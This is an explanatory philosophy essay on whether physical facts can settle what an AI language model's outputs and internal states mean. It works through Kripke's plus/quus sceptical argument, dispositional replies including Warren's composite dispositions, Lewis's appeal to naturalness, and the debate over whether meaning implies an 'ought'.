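# Can Physical Facts Alone Fix What an AI System's Representations Mean?

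## The question and the terms it uses

Words, maps, beliefs and the needle of a fuel gauge all stand for something. Philosophers of mind and language have long asked whether physical facts are enough to settle what such things stand for. The modern form of the question comes mainly from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, and philosophers now ask it about artificial intelligence as well.

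Suppose someone types "68 + 57" into a chatbot and "125" appears on the screen. Most people would say that the chatbot correctly answered a question about numbers. A purely physical description would include voltages in a data centre and a pattern of lit pixels, but it wouldn't explain what makes that pattern about the number 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* mentions a view on which numbers may not be in space and time. If they aren't, no signal could travel from the number to the machine. The physical description also wouldn't explain what makes the output correct rather than merely expected.

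The chatbot's workings show how much those two can differ. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the steps. The model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), encodes each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and estimates how probable each possible next token is. Training compares this estimate with the token that did follow, then adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors. Developers usually train the model further, either to make the kinds of answer that people rate highly more probable or to improve its success at tasks.

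Coelho Mollo and Millière, like most people who write about such models, call the token that actually came next "correct", meaning only that it was the one in the text. If the training text had contained the misprint "68 + 57 = 126" a million times, "126" would have become the probable output, and most people would call it a mistake. (Training on preferences adds a second measure, what raters like, and raters can like a false answer.) But calling "126" a mistake assumes that the machine's "+" stands for addition. Someone could reply that it stands for a different function, whose value for 68 and 57 is 126, and that the machine made no mistake. It is hard to name a fact about the machine that refutes this reply.

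Kripke used the same sum to introduce a sceptic who holds that no fact about a person settles whether she meant addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) extend the case to LLMs in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, replacing the person's finite history of use with finite training data.

### Content, correctness and aboutness

The content of a representation is what it means or is about. The sentence "68 + 57 = 125" has the content that 68 plus 57 is 125, and a belief can have the same content. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) treats puzzles about language and puzzles about thought together.

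A correctness condition is the condition under which a representation is true or accurate, or a word is rightly applied. "Green" applies correctly to an object if the object is green. Desires and intentions have similar conditions. If someone intends to see Wednesday's play, going to the theatre on Wednesday accords with that intention, and staying at home does not.

Whether a belief is correct depends on what the world is like and on the belief's content, and only the source of the content is in dispute here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person's belief that today is sunny. The belief is true because today is sunny and because that is what the belief says. If its content were that today is rainy, it would be false in the same weather. Likewise, the dispute over the chatbot's output is about what gives it the content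 that 68 plus 57 is 125, since nobody doubts the sum itself.

Philosophers largely agree that meaningful expressions have correctness conditions of some kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) counts this as part of the concept of meaning. They disagree about normativism, the view that there can be no meaning or content without norms about what one ought or may do.

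The set of things a word applies to may not fully determine its content. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) adapts an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. "Renate" (a creature with kidneys) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart) are true of exactly the same animals, yet "Dolly is a renate" and "Dolly is a cordate" give different information about Dolly. A theory of content that specified only the set of animals would miss this difference.

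Intentionality is the property of being about something, or at least purporting to be. The name "Zeus" has it even though Zeus does not exist. Intentionality differs from intending to act. An intention to finish an article has intentionality, but so do the belief that the article is late and a fuel gauge. Whether a network's internal states have intentionality is therefore a different question from whether the network has plans.

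Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, held that only mental phenomena have it. The fuel gauge seems to be a counterexample, and the usual defence of his view distinguishes original from derived content. Derived content comes from interpretation, as when the sentences in a book have content because writers and readers interpret them, an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*. Original content does not depend on anyone else's interpretation or intentions. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains why something apparently must have original content. If a sentence about Elvis visiting Paris gets its truth condition from speakers' mental states, and those states get theirs from further mental states that interpret them, the explanation never ends.

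Not everyone accepts the distinction between original and derived content. Aizawa and Adams's *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) defends original content for thoughts against Daniel Dennett, who, on their reading, appears to argue both that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction to draw. The chatbot's "125" can easily have derived content. It can mean 125 in the way a pocket calculator's display does, because users read it as a number. The dispute is over whether it would mean 125 without such readers.

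Finally, content is determinate if only one assignment of meanings is correct, rather than several fitting the facts equally well. A complete inventory of the relevant facts does not guarantee this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity stresses, one also needs a principle that leads from the facts to the meanings, since without one the same facts can go with any meanings. Suppose an engineer has recorded every activation in the network. To conclude that a certain pattern represents 57, she needs a scheme for mapping patterns to numbers, and a different scheme will map the same pattern to 58.

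### Three things that might have content

When a chatbot answers an addition question, the network's internal states, the sentence it outputs, and the system as a speaker could each have content. A pattern of activation might represent the number 57. The string "125" might mean 125. The system itself might assert that the sum is 125, as a person does when they say it and mean it.

Something can contain meaningful sentences without asserting anything, as a book does. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use "word" for a string of symbols that may or may not mean anything, so everyone can agree that language models output words and argue about whether those words are meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some LLMs can have internal states and outputs with meaning of their own, but take no position on whether such models understand anything or perform linguistic acts. *The Outputs of Large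 Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that an LLM's outputs have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions are in place, and that an LLM cannot plausibly have them. So two people who disagree about whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything may disagree about whether a sentence needs a speaker to have meaning.

Kripke's sceptical argument doesn't depend on any of this. Paul Boghossian, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following quotes, observed that the sceptical arguments rely on features of content and use no facts about the things that have it. If these arguments work, they apply to anything with content, mental or not, including human thoughts.

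### Which physical facts

Philosophers in this debate use "physical facts" to mean, roughly, facts that one can state without words like "means", "refers" or "believes". The phrase "physical facts alone" has a narrow and a wide reading. The narrow reading covers only the machine's internal state (its weights, activations and circuits) and what the machine would do because of it. The wide reading adds the training history, the surroundings and the users.

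The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last microphysical detail. Her canvas has the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, and the colours depend on narrow facts about the canvas. But it is not an El Greco, because El Greco did not paint it. Authorship depends on wide facts, so inspecting the canvas alone could not reveal that it is a forgery.

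Content, like authorship, may depend on something's history and not only on its present physical state. Two computers could have identical weights even though one acquired them through training on human text and the other through a freak random process. If the first computer's "Paris" is about Paris and the second's is not, then narrow facts, which concern only the computer's internal state, do not fix content, though wide facts, which include its history, still might. The same puzzle arises for people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it seems essential to the belief that it is about a particular man, whom she may never have seen.

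The users complicate the wide reading. Facts about their brains, their keystrokes and the sounds they make are physical, but the fact that they mean addition by "+" is about content, and anyone who counts it as physical needs to explain why.

### Three senses of "fix"

"Fix" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, B fixes A if A supervenes on B, which means that A cannot differ unless B does. For example, the arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on the canvas's microphysical properties, because nobody can change the arrangement without changing those properties.

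Supervenience is only a pattern of variation, however, and sometimes the pattern is trivial. Everything must be identical with itself, so no two things can differ in self-identity. Self-identity therefore supervenes on every property, including being an antique. By the same reasoning, the fact that 68 plus 57 is 125 supervenes on the state of any computer, even though computers don't make it true.

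The second sense is ground. A fact's ground consists of the facts in virtue of which it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) opens with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The employer's decisions about pay and benefits caused the strike, not the picketing. Picketing is also not the same thing as striking, because drivers can strike by following every safety rule so carefully that work slows down. The picketing is only a partial ground, since a full one would include the fact that the picketers drive for the company. Ground also has a direction, which supervenience need not have. *Metaphysical grounding* (Bliss, 2020) describes the common view that nothing grounds itself and two facts cannot ground each other.

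Reduction is the most demanding of the three. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, heat reduces to the kinetic energy of molecules. Heat is nothing over and above that energy, but it is still real. The oxygen theory, by contrast, eliminated phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Philosophers who hope to reduce content want to show that it, like heat, is real but nothing over and above something else. Speaks quotes Jerry Fodor's statement of this hope: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

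Reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience doesn't guarantee reduction or ground. So one can accept that two physically identical worlds would also be identical in everything that anyone in them means, and still deny that the physical facts explain the meanings. Ground usually matters most in the debate about machines, because the puzzle was to find the facts that make "+" mean addition.

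### The argument in outline

The argument that physical facts are not enough is short:

1. A representation has content only if there is a determinate standard by which it counts as correct or incorrect.
2. Physical facts alone supply no such standard.
3. So physical facts alone do not fix content.

The inference assumes that whatever fixes a content also fixes the standard that goes with it. For example, if "+" means addition, "125" is right and "126" is wrong. This assumption seems safe, so the dispute is over the premises. Premise 1 is almost obviously true if a standard is just a correctness condition, but much less obvious if a standard is something one ought to obey. Some philosophers also think the word "determinate" makes the premise too strong.

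The argument depends mostly on premise 2, whose strength varies with how the terms above are read. On a narrow reading, the premise is only that the machine's internals don't fix what its representations mean, and many who want a physical account of content would happily agree. On a wide reading, it is the far bolder claim that even the physical facts about every speaker's brain and the whole history of the language don't fix what those representations mean.

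The conclusion does not imply that the chatbot's output is meaningless unless one adds that nothing else supplies the standard either. Because neither premise mentions machines, anyone who applies the conclusion to LLMs but not to human beings has to identify a difference between them that gives humans a standard.

Philosophers have several possible responses:

- Accept that no fact about an individual makes her words mean what they do, and defend talk of meaning by appeal to a community's practice of correction, as Kripke does on Wittgenstein's behalf.
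- Look for the standard in dispositions, that is, in what a speaker or a machine would do under stated conditions.
- Keep correctness conditions but deny that they bring any "ought" with them, which leaves a physical theory less to account for.
- Argue that the physical organisation of a device settles which function it computes.
- Derive content from the causes of a state, from what selection or training shaped it to do, or from a structure it shares with what it represents.
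- Derive it from the intentions of speakers, from the linguistic community whose words the machine reuses, or, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes for LLMs, from the intentions behind a system's design.
- Hold that conscious experience supplies what the other physical and functional facts do not.
- Treat facts about meaning as basic, with no need of a ground in anything else.
- Give up determinacy, and allow that several assignments of content may be equally good.

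## Why past use and dispositions do not seem to fix a rule

Kripke's example begins with someone who, like everybody, has done only finitely many sums. Call her Jones, and suppose that she has never added a number larger than 56. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers "125". A sceptic then tells her that she should have answered "5". He doesn't dispute her arithmetic. He suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus" for short:

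- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Jones's past sums don't settle whether she means plus or quus by "+". She has answered "4" to "2 + 2" and "110" to "55 + 55", and these answers, like all her others, are right on either meaning. The sceptic could also use a number other than 57. Everyone has a largest number that they have ever added, and the sceptic can define a function that departs from addition just above it.

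The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" might be correct. It is arithmetically correct whatever anyone means, but it is correct in what Kripke called the metalinguistic sense only if Jones has been using "+" to mean addition. The sceptic questions only the metalinguistic sense. Kripke thought the quus hypothesis wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the challenge is to identify that fact.

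The sceptic begins by doubting only what Jones's words meant in the past, because the two of them need a common language to argue in. But if nothing settled what she meant then, nothing settles what her words mean now either.

### What the sceptic grants

Kripke's puzzle differs from David Hume's doubt about induction. Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect past regularities to continue. A sceptic of his kind might say that Jones's record gives no reason to predict that she will answer "125" next time. Kripke's sceptic can accept that prediction and still ask whether she means plus or quus. Suppose it is certain that she will answer "125" to this question every day for the rest of her life. If she means quus, she will be wrong every day.

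He also grants Jones a perfect memory, faultless reasoning and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following explains, this separates him from someone who merely doubts what people can know. If Jones still can't find the fact that makes it addition, he concludes that there isn't one.

### Past sums, instructions and images

Kripke argued in a footnote, quoted in Guardo (2023), *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, that the sceptical problem would remain even if Jones had done more sums. Suppose Jones had thought of every case in the addition table and had told herself to reply "125" whenever anyone asked for 68 + 57. The sceptic could still give those directions a non-standard reading. Guardo illustrates this with a function called "grus". In the past, x grus y equalled x plus y, but from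 now on it always equals 5. If Jones has answered "112" to "56 + 56" a thousand times, all those answers were right whether she meant plus or grus, but the next correct answer is 112 if she means plus and 5 if she means grus.

Jones may protest that she didn't learn addition from examples alone. She learned a procedure, such as making two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, which seems to rule out 5. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by the words that describe the procedure. Perhaps by "count" she meant what Kripke called "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. All her past counting fits quounting. She could explain "count" with a further instruction, but its words would need explaining too, and eventually she would run out of instructions.

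Mental images do not seem to fix a rule either. Wittgenstein imagined a picture of an old man on a steep path, leaning on a stick. Most people see him as walking up, but the picture would look the same if he were sliding down. Similarly, a mental image of two heaps coming together would fit both plus and quus. A special feeling of meaning addition would not help, since it is hard to see how a feeling, any more than a headache, could make 125 the right answer to anything. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) treats as indisputable Kripke's verdict that neither actual use nor conscious experience fixes the rule, but Kripke's rejection of dispositions is controversial.

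### Three objections to dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, Jones was disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57" before anyone asked her. If what she means depends on what she would say as well as what she has said, the sceptic's original function is ruled out, because she was never disposed to say "5".

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, states the basic form of the dispositional theory. Jones means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numerals that stand for numbers m and n, she is disposed to answer a question about "m + n" with a numeral for their sum. Dispositionalists must describe these dispositions without mentioning what she means.

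Kripke's objection from finitude is that Jones's dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she isn't disposed to give any answer about their sum. Boghossian calls such numbers inaccessible. He calls a function quus-like if it agrees with addition up to some inaccessible number and diverges after that, for instance by always giving 5. There are infinitely many quus-like functions, and Jones's dispositions match each of them as well as they match addition. Exponents let her write enormous numbers in a small space, but there is still a largest number she can compute with, and she would have to define exponents in words whose meaning was already settled. Kripke pointed out that machines have the same limit, since any real machine is finite.

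The objection from error is that people are sometimes disposed to get sums wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so answers "28" to "19 + 19". Most people would say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. On the basic dispositional theory, though, Smith means whichever function matches Smith's answers. That function is addition without carrying, and its value for 19 and 19 is 28, so Smith has made no mistake. A dispositionalist can't avoid this objection by counting only the dispositions to answer correctly, because the dispositions were supposed to settle which answers are correct.

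Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what Jones will say, whereas meaning concerns what she should say. If she means addition, she should answer "125", even when she is tired and disposed to say "115". In his words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Philosophers dispute whether meaning implies an "ought", but the objections from finitude and error don't depend on the answer.

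### Idealised conditions

An obvious repair is to ask what Jones would say if she had a clear head, a long enough life and enough memory. Kripke doubted that anyone can know this. Giving her extra brain matter, for example, might drive her mad. Jerry Fodor replied in 1990 that scientists idealise like this all the time. Physicists accept the ideal gas law, which describes perfectly elastic molecules, without having to say what the world would be like if such molecules existed.

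Fodor is right that idealising is respectable, but Jones's case differs from that of gases. Real gases come closer to the ideal law as their pressure falls, so physicists can tell from measurements which law to idealise towards. As Jones takes more care, her answers come closer to addition, but they come equally close to every quus-like function, because those functions differ from addition only where she gives no answers. To predict that a bigger brain would go on producing sums, one has to assume that its owner would still mean addition. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) quotes a passage in which Kripke makes this charge himself. He grants that the prediction is true, but only because of what Jones already intends by "+", and the sceptic is asking what that intention consists in.

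Simon Blackburn suggested, without appealing to a bigger brain, that Jones may be disposed to give sums for numbers she will never reach. He compared her to a glass on Earth, which is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its present structure. Jones, however, might need a brain the size of the universe to give those sums. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world champion.

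Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, asks which conditions the dispositionalist should count as ideal. If these conditions include extra brain matter, Jones's answers depend on a property she doesn't have, and a diamond cup isn't fragile just because it would break if someone first gave it the structure of glass. If they include only a very long life and a lifelong supply of pencils and paper, Jones can rely on the brain she has, but that brain may habitually make errors that can't be corrected. The dispositionalist could look for other conditions, in which her actual brain produces only sums. But the only reason to prefer those conditions would be that they yield sums, and this is a reason only if "+" means addition.

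*Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* instead treats the disposition as a real state that causes a person's answers, and leaves it to science to identify that state. On this view, people acquire the state through learning, within innate limits. Neuroscientists could perhaps find such a state in Smith, but it would cause the "28" as well as the correct answers, and they couldn't tell from the state alone which answers were mistakes.

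### Jared Warren's composite dispositions

In 2020 Jared Warren proposed a version of the dispositional theory that doesn't require bigger brains. Guardo explains it with a series of sums. For small numbers, a person is disposed to give the answer immediately. Asked for 1,091 + 2,906, she would work through the columns and then answer "3,997", which Warren calls a complex disposition. Someone adding 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825 might be so slow that he would die by the fourteenth column. He isn't disposed to produce the whole answer, even in stages, but he is disposed to add 9 and 5, write 4 and carry 1, and do whatever each of the other columns requires. Warren says the adder has a composite disposition to give the sum, because these linked dispositions would jointly produce it. Since each column requires only a small sum, composite dispositions seem to extend to the inaccessible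 numbers.

Guardo finds this a promising answer to the finitude objection, but he compares having a composite disposition to buying the bricks for a house rather than the house itself. The slow adder is disposed to carry out each column step, but the sceptic can ask what makes these steps part of addition, since they would also serve in a procedure that stops after some vast number of columns and writes "5". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to Blackburn's appeal to the procedure a person is using, because using a procedure is already following a rule. The same objection applies to the reply that the adder is using the ordinary procedure.

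Composite dispositions don't help with error either, because Smith's small steps add up to large sums without carrying. Warren therefore counts only dispositions that meet three conditions:

- Normal: nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- General: she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations.
- Stable: the more often she tries the problem afresh, the closer the share of other answers gets to zero.

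These conditions deal with many ordinary mistakes. What Jones says after an evening's drinking, for example, no longer affects what she means by "+".

Berg sees a problem with each condition. Jones's dispositions would be different without oxygen, but nobody would say that oxygen interferes with her thinking. Warren therefore needs a way to tell interference from normal support. He appeals to the circumstances in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Berg has doubts about this answer but doesn't press them.

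The generality condition has trouble with ambiguous words. Someone may use "bank" to mean a financial bank nearly all the time and a river bank once a year, and the yearly use isn't a mistake. To avoid counting it as one, Warren would have to sort the speaker's uses of "bank" into classes, and it is hard to see how to do that without knowing what the speaker meant on each occasion.

Berg's example for the stability condition is a standard on which "+" stands for quaddition on every prime-numbered try and for addition on all the others. Suppose Jones answers "125" to "68 + 57" every time. By this standard, she is wrong on her second, third, fifth, seventh and every later prime-numbered try. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 among the first 100 numbers, 168 among the first 1,000 and 78,498 among the first million. The share of her answers that are wrong by this standard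 therefore approaches zero, so the stability condition does not distinguish it from addition.

Warren could reply that addition fits all of Jones's answers, while the odd standard fits only most of them. This reply would work if people never made mistakes. But if someone does make mistakes, a function that fits all of their answers also fits the mistakes, which is how the objection from error arose.

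Suppose Warren's conditions do select the dispositions that match addition. Guardo still asks why those dispositions should be the ones that count. Jones is also disposed to give other answers when drunk or exhausted, and those dispositions are just as real. It would be circular to prefer the sober ones because they give the right answers. Guardo calls this the Privilege Argument. On this view, Warren has shown only that if his favoured dispositions determine correct use, then people aren't hopelessly wrong about most of their own words. Guardo thinks it is fair to demand a reason for favouring them, because other sciences meet such demands. Neuroscientists who locate general knowledge in the neocortex, for example, can point to patients with brain lesions and to brain imaging.

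How damaging this is depends on the kind of reduction a dispositionalist has in mind. Guardo argues against the claim that meaning reduces to dispositions a priori, by analysis of the concept. A dispositionalist might instead claim an empirical discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by analysing concepts. Boghossian reports that Scott Soames thought Kripke's whole argument equivocated between these two kinds of reduction. But chemists still had reasons to identify water with H2O, since this explains why water freezes at 0°C and becomes less dense as it does so. A dispositionalist would have to find something about correctness that sober, stable answers explain and drunken ones don't. They might start from the fact that people use their sober answers to overrule their drunken ones, but they would then have to describe overruling without mentioning correctness.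 Guardo doesn't claim to have ruled out every such attempt.

In the later paper Guardo argues that dispositions can't rule out grus, whatever conditions are placed on the dispositions. To rule it out, Jones would need dispositions about particular dates, such as a disposition to answer "125" if someone asks for 68 + 57 on her fiftieth birthday. If her dispositions don't distinguish dates, they are too coarse, and if they do, they involve a representation of her birthday, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a representation of that day. The second half of this dilemma seems weak, because a banana is disposed to be brown by next week without representing next week.

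### David Lewis on natural functions

In a 1983 paper, David Lewis looked for something besides dispositions to decide between addition and quaddition. He defended what he called the naive solution, that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different. Quadding is therefore "worse by a disjunction", as he put it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On his view, nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases.

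On one reading, Lewis's general theory behind this is that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits the speaker's use of it. Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Until that time, everything Jones has called "green" is also grue. But green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, which makes green the more natural property. So on this reading, "green" means green and "+" means addition.

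This proposal has several strengths. Lewis also needed naturalness to explain what laws of nature are, so he didn't introduce it only to answer the sceptic. The proposal would supply a principle for getting from the facts about Jones to what she means, which no list of her dispositions can do. It also seems compatible with physicalism, because physically identical speakers in physically identical surroundings would get the same interpretation.

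Boghossian's main doubt is whether naturalness applies to mathematics at all. He sees no obvious notion of it that covers both physical properties, such as charge, and functions on numbers. Comparing the lengths of definitions can't measure naturalness, because length depends on which words a language already has. People also use functions that have a break in them. A car park might charge nothing for the first hour and £5 for anything longer, and people who talk about its fee mean exactly that. Lewis can say that these people, unlike Jones, have something in mind that marks the break. But what they have in mind is an instruction, which also needs interpreting. Naturalness would have to fix the meaning of that instruction too, without favouring a function that has no break.

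Other objections concern self-knowledge. Jones can tell that "125" fits what she means without working out which hypothesis about her past behaviour is simplest. People also normally have authority about what they mean, which would be odd if their meaning depended on how natural a function is. Kripke and Crispin Wright used considerations like these against an appeal to simplicity, and the encyclopedia entry suggests that they apply to Lewis too. They matter if, as Wright thinks, an answer to the sceptic has to explain how people know what they mean, but they matter less to the question of what makes Jones mean addition, because she needn't consult the fact that settles it. William Child's objection is closer to that question. If the structure of reality determines which function Jones means, the account looks like a form of platonism about meaning, and one may wonder what is left for the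 speaker to contribute.

### What remains without the "ought"

Even if Kripke was wrong and meaning implies nothing about what anyone ought to do, whatever makes "+" mean addition must still settle which answers are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the extensionality condition and notes that those who hope to reduce meaning, such as Fodor and Ruth Millikan, seem to accept it along with their opponents. The objections from finitude and error rely only on this condition. The Privilege Argument doesn't need a strong "ought" either, since Guardo appeals at most to what Jones should say if she wants to tell the truth.

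Boghossian sets the normativity argument aside for two reasons. He doubts that meaning is normative in the strict sense. And even if the concept of meaning were normative, meaning itself might still be a disposition, just as a utilitarian can hold that goodness consists in promoting happiness without thinking that "good" and "promotes happiness" are synonyms. He argues instead from explanation. Jones is disposed to say "125" partly because she means addition. If meaning addition were the same thing as having that disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself, and nothing explains itself. This argument is less secure than the ones from finitude and error. A dispositionalist can say that the wiring of Jones's brain explains her disposition, and the argument doesn't apply to someone who claims only that meaning supervenes on dispositions.

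His main conclusion is that if only naturalistic (physical and functional) facts determine what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. To reach it, he must also show that no other naturalistic facts succeed where dispositions fail. The case against dispositions leaves open whether a word's causal history or its use by other speakers might determine what it means. It also gives no reason to treat Jones differently from a machine, since both have finite capacities and make errors.

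The objection from finitude leaves everyday sums unaffected, because the quus-like functions it relies on differ from addition only at numbers that nobody can reach. All of them give 125 for 68 + 57, so "5" is still wrong. But the objection would leave some general statements without a settled truth value. For example, "The sum of two even numbers is always even" is true of addition but false of a function that gives 5 for all sufficiently large numbers. The objection from error affects everyday sums too. Smith's "28" is a mistake only if some of Smith's dispositions count towards what "+" means and others don't, and neither Fodor's idealisation nor Warren's conditions clearly separate them without relying on what Smith meant.

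## Whether meaning something implies an ought

Kripke claims that meaning concerns what Jones should say, not what she will say. This threatens accounts of meaning based on brain states, causes or training histories, as well as those based on dispositions. All of these are matters of what happens or would happen, so it is hard to see how any of them could determine what she should say.

Boghossian gave the best-known argument for this "should" in 1989. If "green" means green, then the word applies correctly to green things and nothing else. Boghossian concludes that the word's having a meaning implies "a whole set of normative truths about my behavior with that expression". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity calls this the simple argument. Everyone accepts that "green" has a correctness condition, but critics deny that a correctness condition implies an "ought",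 as the argument requires.

### Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Anandi Hattiangadi's 2007 book distinguishes two claims, according to the review *Oughts and Thoughts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose Maria means table by "table". One claim is that she applies the word correctly to a thing if and only if it is a table. The other is that she ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if it is a table. Hattiangadi accepts the first claim, but "correct" in it only describes a use of the word, so it doesn't imply anything about what Maria ought to do.

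Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, in *Against Content Normativity* (2009), likewise call the link between content and correctness conditions "normatively innocent". On this view, correctness conditions sort uses of "green" into true and false without implying that anyone ought to use the word truly, just as sorting coin tosses into heads and tails doesn't imply that a coin ought to land heads.

Daniel Whiting thinks the ordinary use of "correct" counts against them. In his example, which Liebesman discusses in *The Normativity of Meaning*, Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet. She also correctly applied "red" to a red object, so she behaved correctly twice. The inference seems to need "correctly" to have the same sense in both premises, and returning the wallet was surely what she ought to have done. But inferences of this form are unreliable. If Sophie correctly enters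 the code of a safe she is robbing, nobody would count that as another time she behaved correctly.

The critics could also allow that "correct" always has the same sense. Perhaps it means that something meets a standard, and only some standards determine what people ought to do. Liebesman's example is the old-fashioned grammarian's standard against ending a sentence with a preposition. A sentence can fail to meet this standard without anyone having done something wrong, although Whiting would deny that such a sentence is really incorrect.

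Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, now agrees with the critics that meaning something does not by itself imply an "ought". A speaker who means addition by "+" and is asked for 68 + 57 ought to say "125" if he wants to tell the truth, but something else if he wants to mislead his audience. Boghossian still calls correctness normative because it involves a standard, as it does when musicians play a score correctly or someone folds a folding bicycle correctly. He thinks a false belief is defective even if, because of misleading evidence, the thinker ought to have held it.

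Some of the disagreement is about the word "normative", and Boghossian reports that other philosophers have cited him both for and against the normativity of meaning. For a physical theory of content, whether meaning implies an "ought" matters more than whether it is called "normative". *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning* argues that only a prescriptive reading, on which meaning implies what speakers ought to do, threatens such a theory.

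### Trying to state the norm

If meaning does bring an "ought" with it, somebody should be able to write it down. For "dog", philosophers have tried versions of these:

1. Jones ought to apply "dog" to a thing if and only if it is a dog.
2. Jones ought to apply "dog" to a thing only if it is a dog.
3. Jones may apply "dog" to a thing if and only if it is a dog.

Norm 1 requires Jones to apply "dog" to every dog. She can't do that, and most philosophers accept that nobody ought to do the impossible. Some defenders reply that the "ought" covers the whole conditional, so that Jones ought either to apply "dog" to all and only dogs or not to mean dog by it. She can do the second. But then ordinary English speakers violate a duty whenever they mean dog by "dog" and don't apply the word to most dogs.

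Whiting once proposed a norm like 2, which doesn't require Jones to go around labelling dogs. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi objected that it doesn't forbid anything either. If Fluffy is a cat, norm 2 implies only that Jones isn't obliged to call Fluffy a dog. That doesn't forbid her to do so, just as she may whistle even though she isn't obliged to.

Whiting then turned to "may", as in norm 3. This norm does forbid Jones to call Fluffy a dog, and it doesn't require the impossible, because nobody has to do everything they may do. But Liebesman imagines a supervillain who will commit genocide unless someone applies "dog" to Fluffy, in which case one plainly ought to do so. Whiting can answer that the norm is only prima facie, meaning that weightier considerations can override it, as an emergency can override a promise.

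Hattiangadi replied that even a prima facie obligation should survive a lack of interest in keeping it. A promise still carries some obligation when the person who made it would rather do something else. But if neither Jones nor her audience cares whether she is speaking the truth, she seems to have no obligation to apply "dog" only to dogs. Whiting insists that misapplying the word would still violate a semantic obligation, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen finds this unconvincing, because such a speaker chooses her word for its meaning. Someone who calls a cat a dog as a joke, for example, needs "dog" to mean dog.

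It is simpler to suppose that the "ought" comes from wanting to speak truly. Hattiangadi compares meaning to the weather. If it is raining, Jones ought to carry an umbrella, but only because she doesn't want to get wet, and a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why she ought to carry one. Verheggen thinks meaning is different from rain. A chess player who wants to castle must move her king and rook in a certain way because that is what castling is, not just a means to it. Similarly, she argues, the meanings of words always dictate something to anyone who wants to say something meaningful. But a false sentence is just as meaningful as a true one, so someone who only wants to say something meaningful can falsely call Fluffy a dog and still succeed.

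Timothy Williamson has proposed that one should assert only what one knows. If there is such a rule, it applies to asserting, not to meaning something by a word. Jones can ask whether Fluffy is a dog, or suppose that Fluffy is one for the sake of argument, and "dog" has its usual meaning although she asserts nothing.

Alan Millar and others have looked for a different kind of mistake. Someone who thinks "arcane" means ancient misuses the word when she calls a temple arcane, even if she is right about the temple's age and it happens to be arcane too. Millar says that by using a word with its public meaning, she commits herself to a shared practice and is disposed to correct herself when she discovers her error. But he doesn't conclude that she ought to follow the practice, since she may have reason to leave it. Critics add that if she always uses "arcane" for ancient things, perhaps the word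 means ancient when she uses it. Her only fault would then be that other people misunderstand her, which matters because she wants to be understood.

### Norms for belief

Belief may seem a better place to look for an "ought", because nobody can defend a false belief by saying they meant to mislead. The obvious norm is that a person ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Like norm 1 for "dog", this norm is far too demanding, because there are more truths than anyone could believe.

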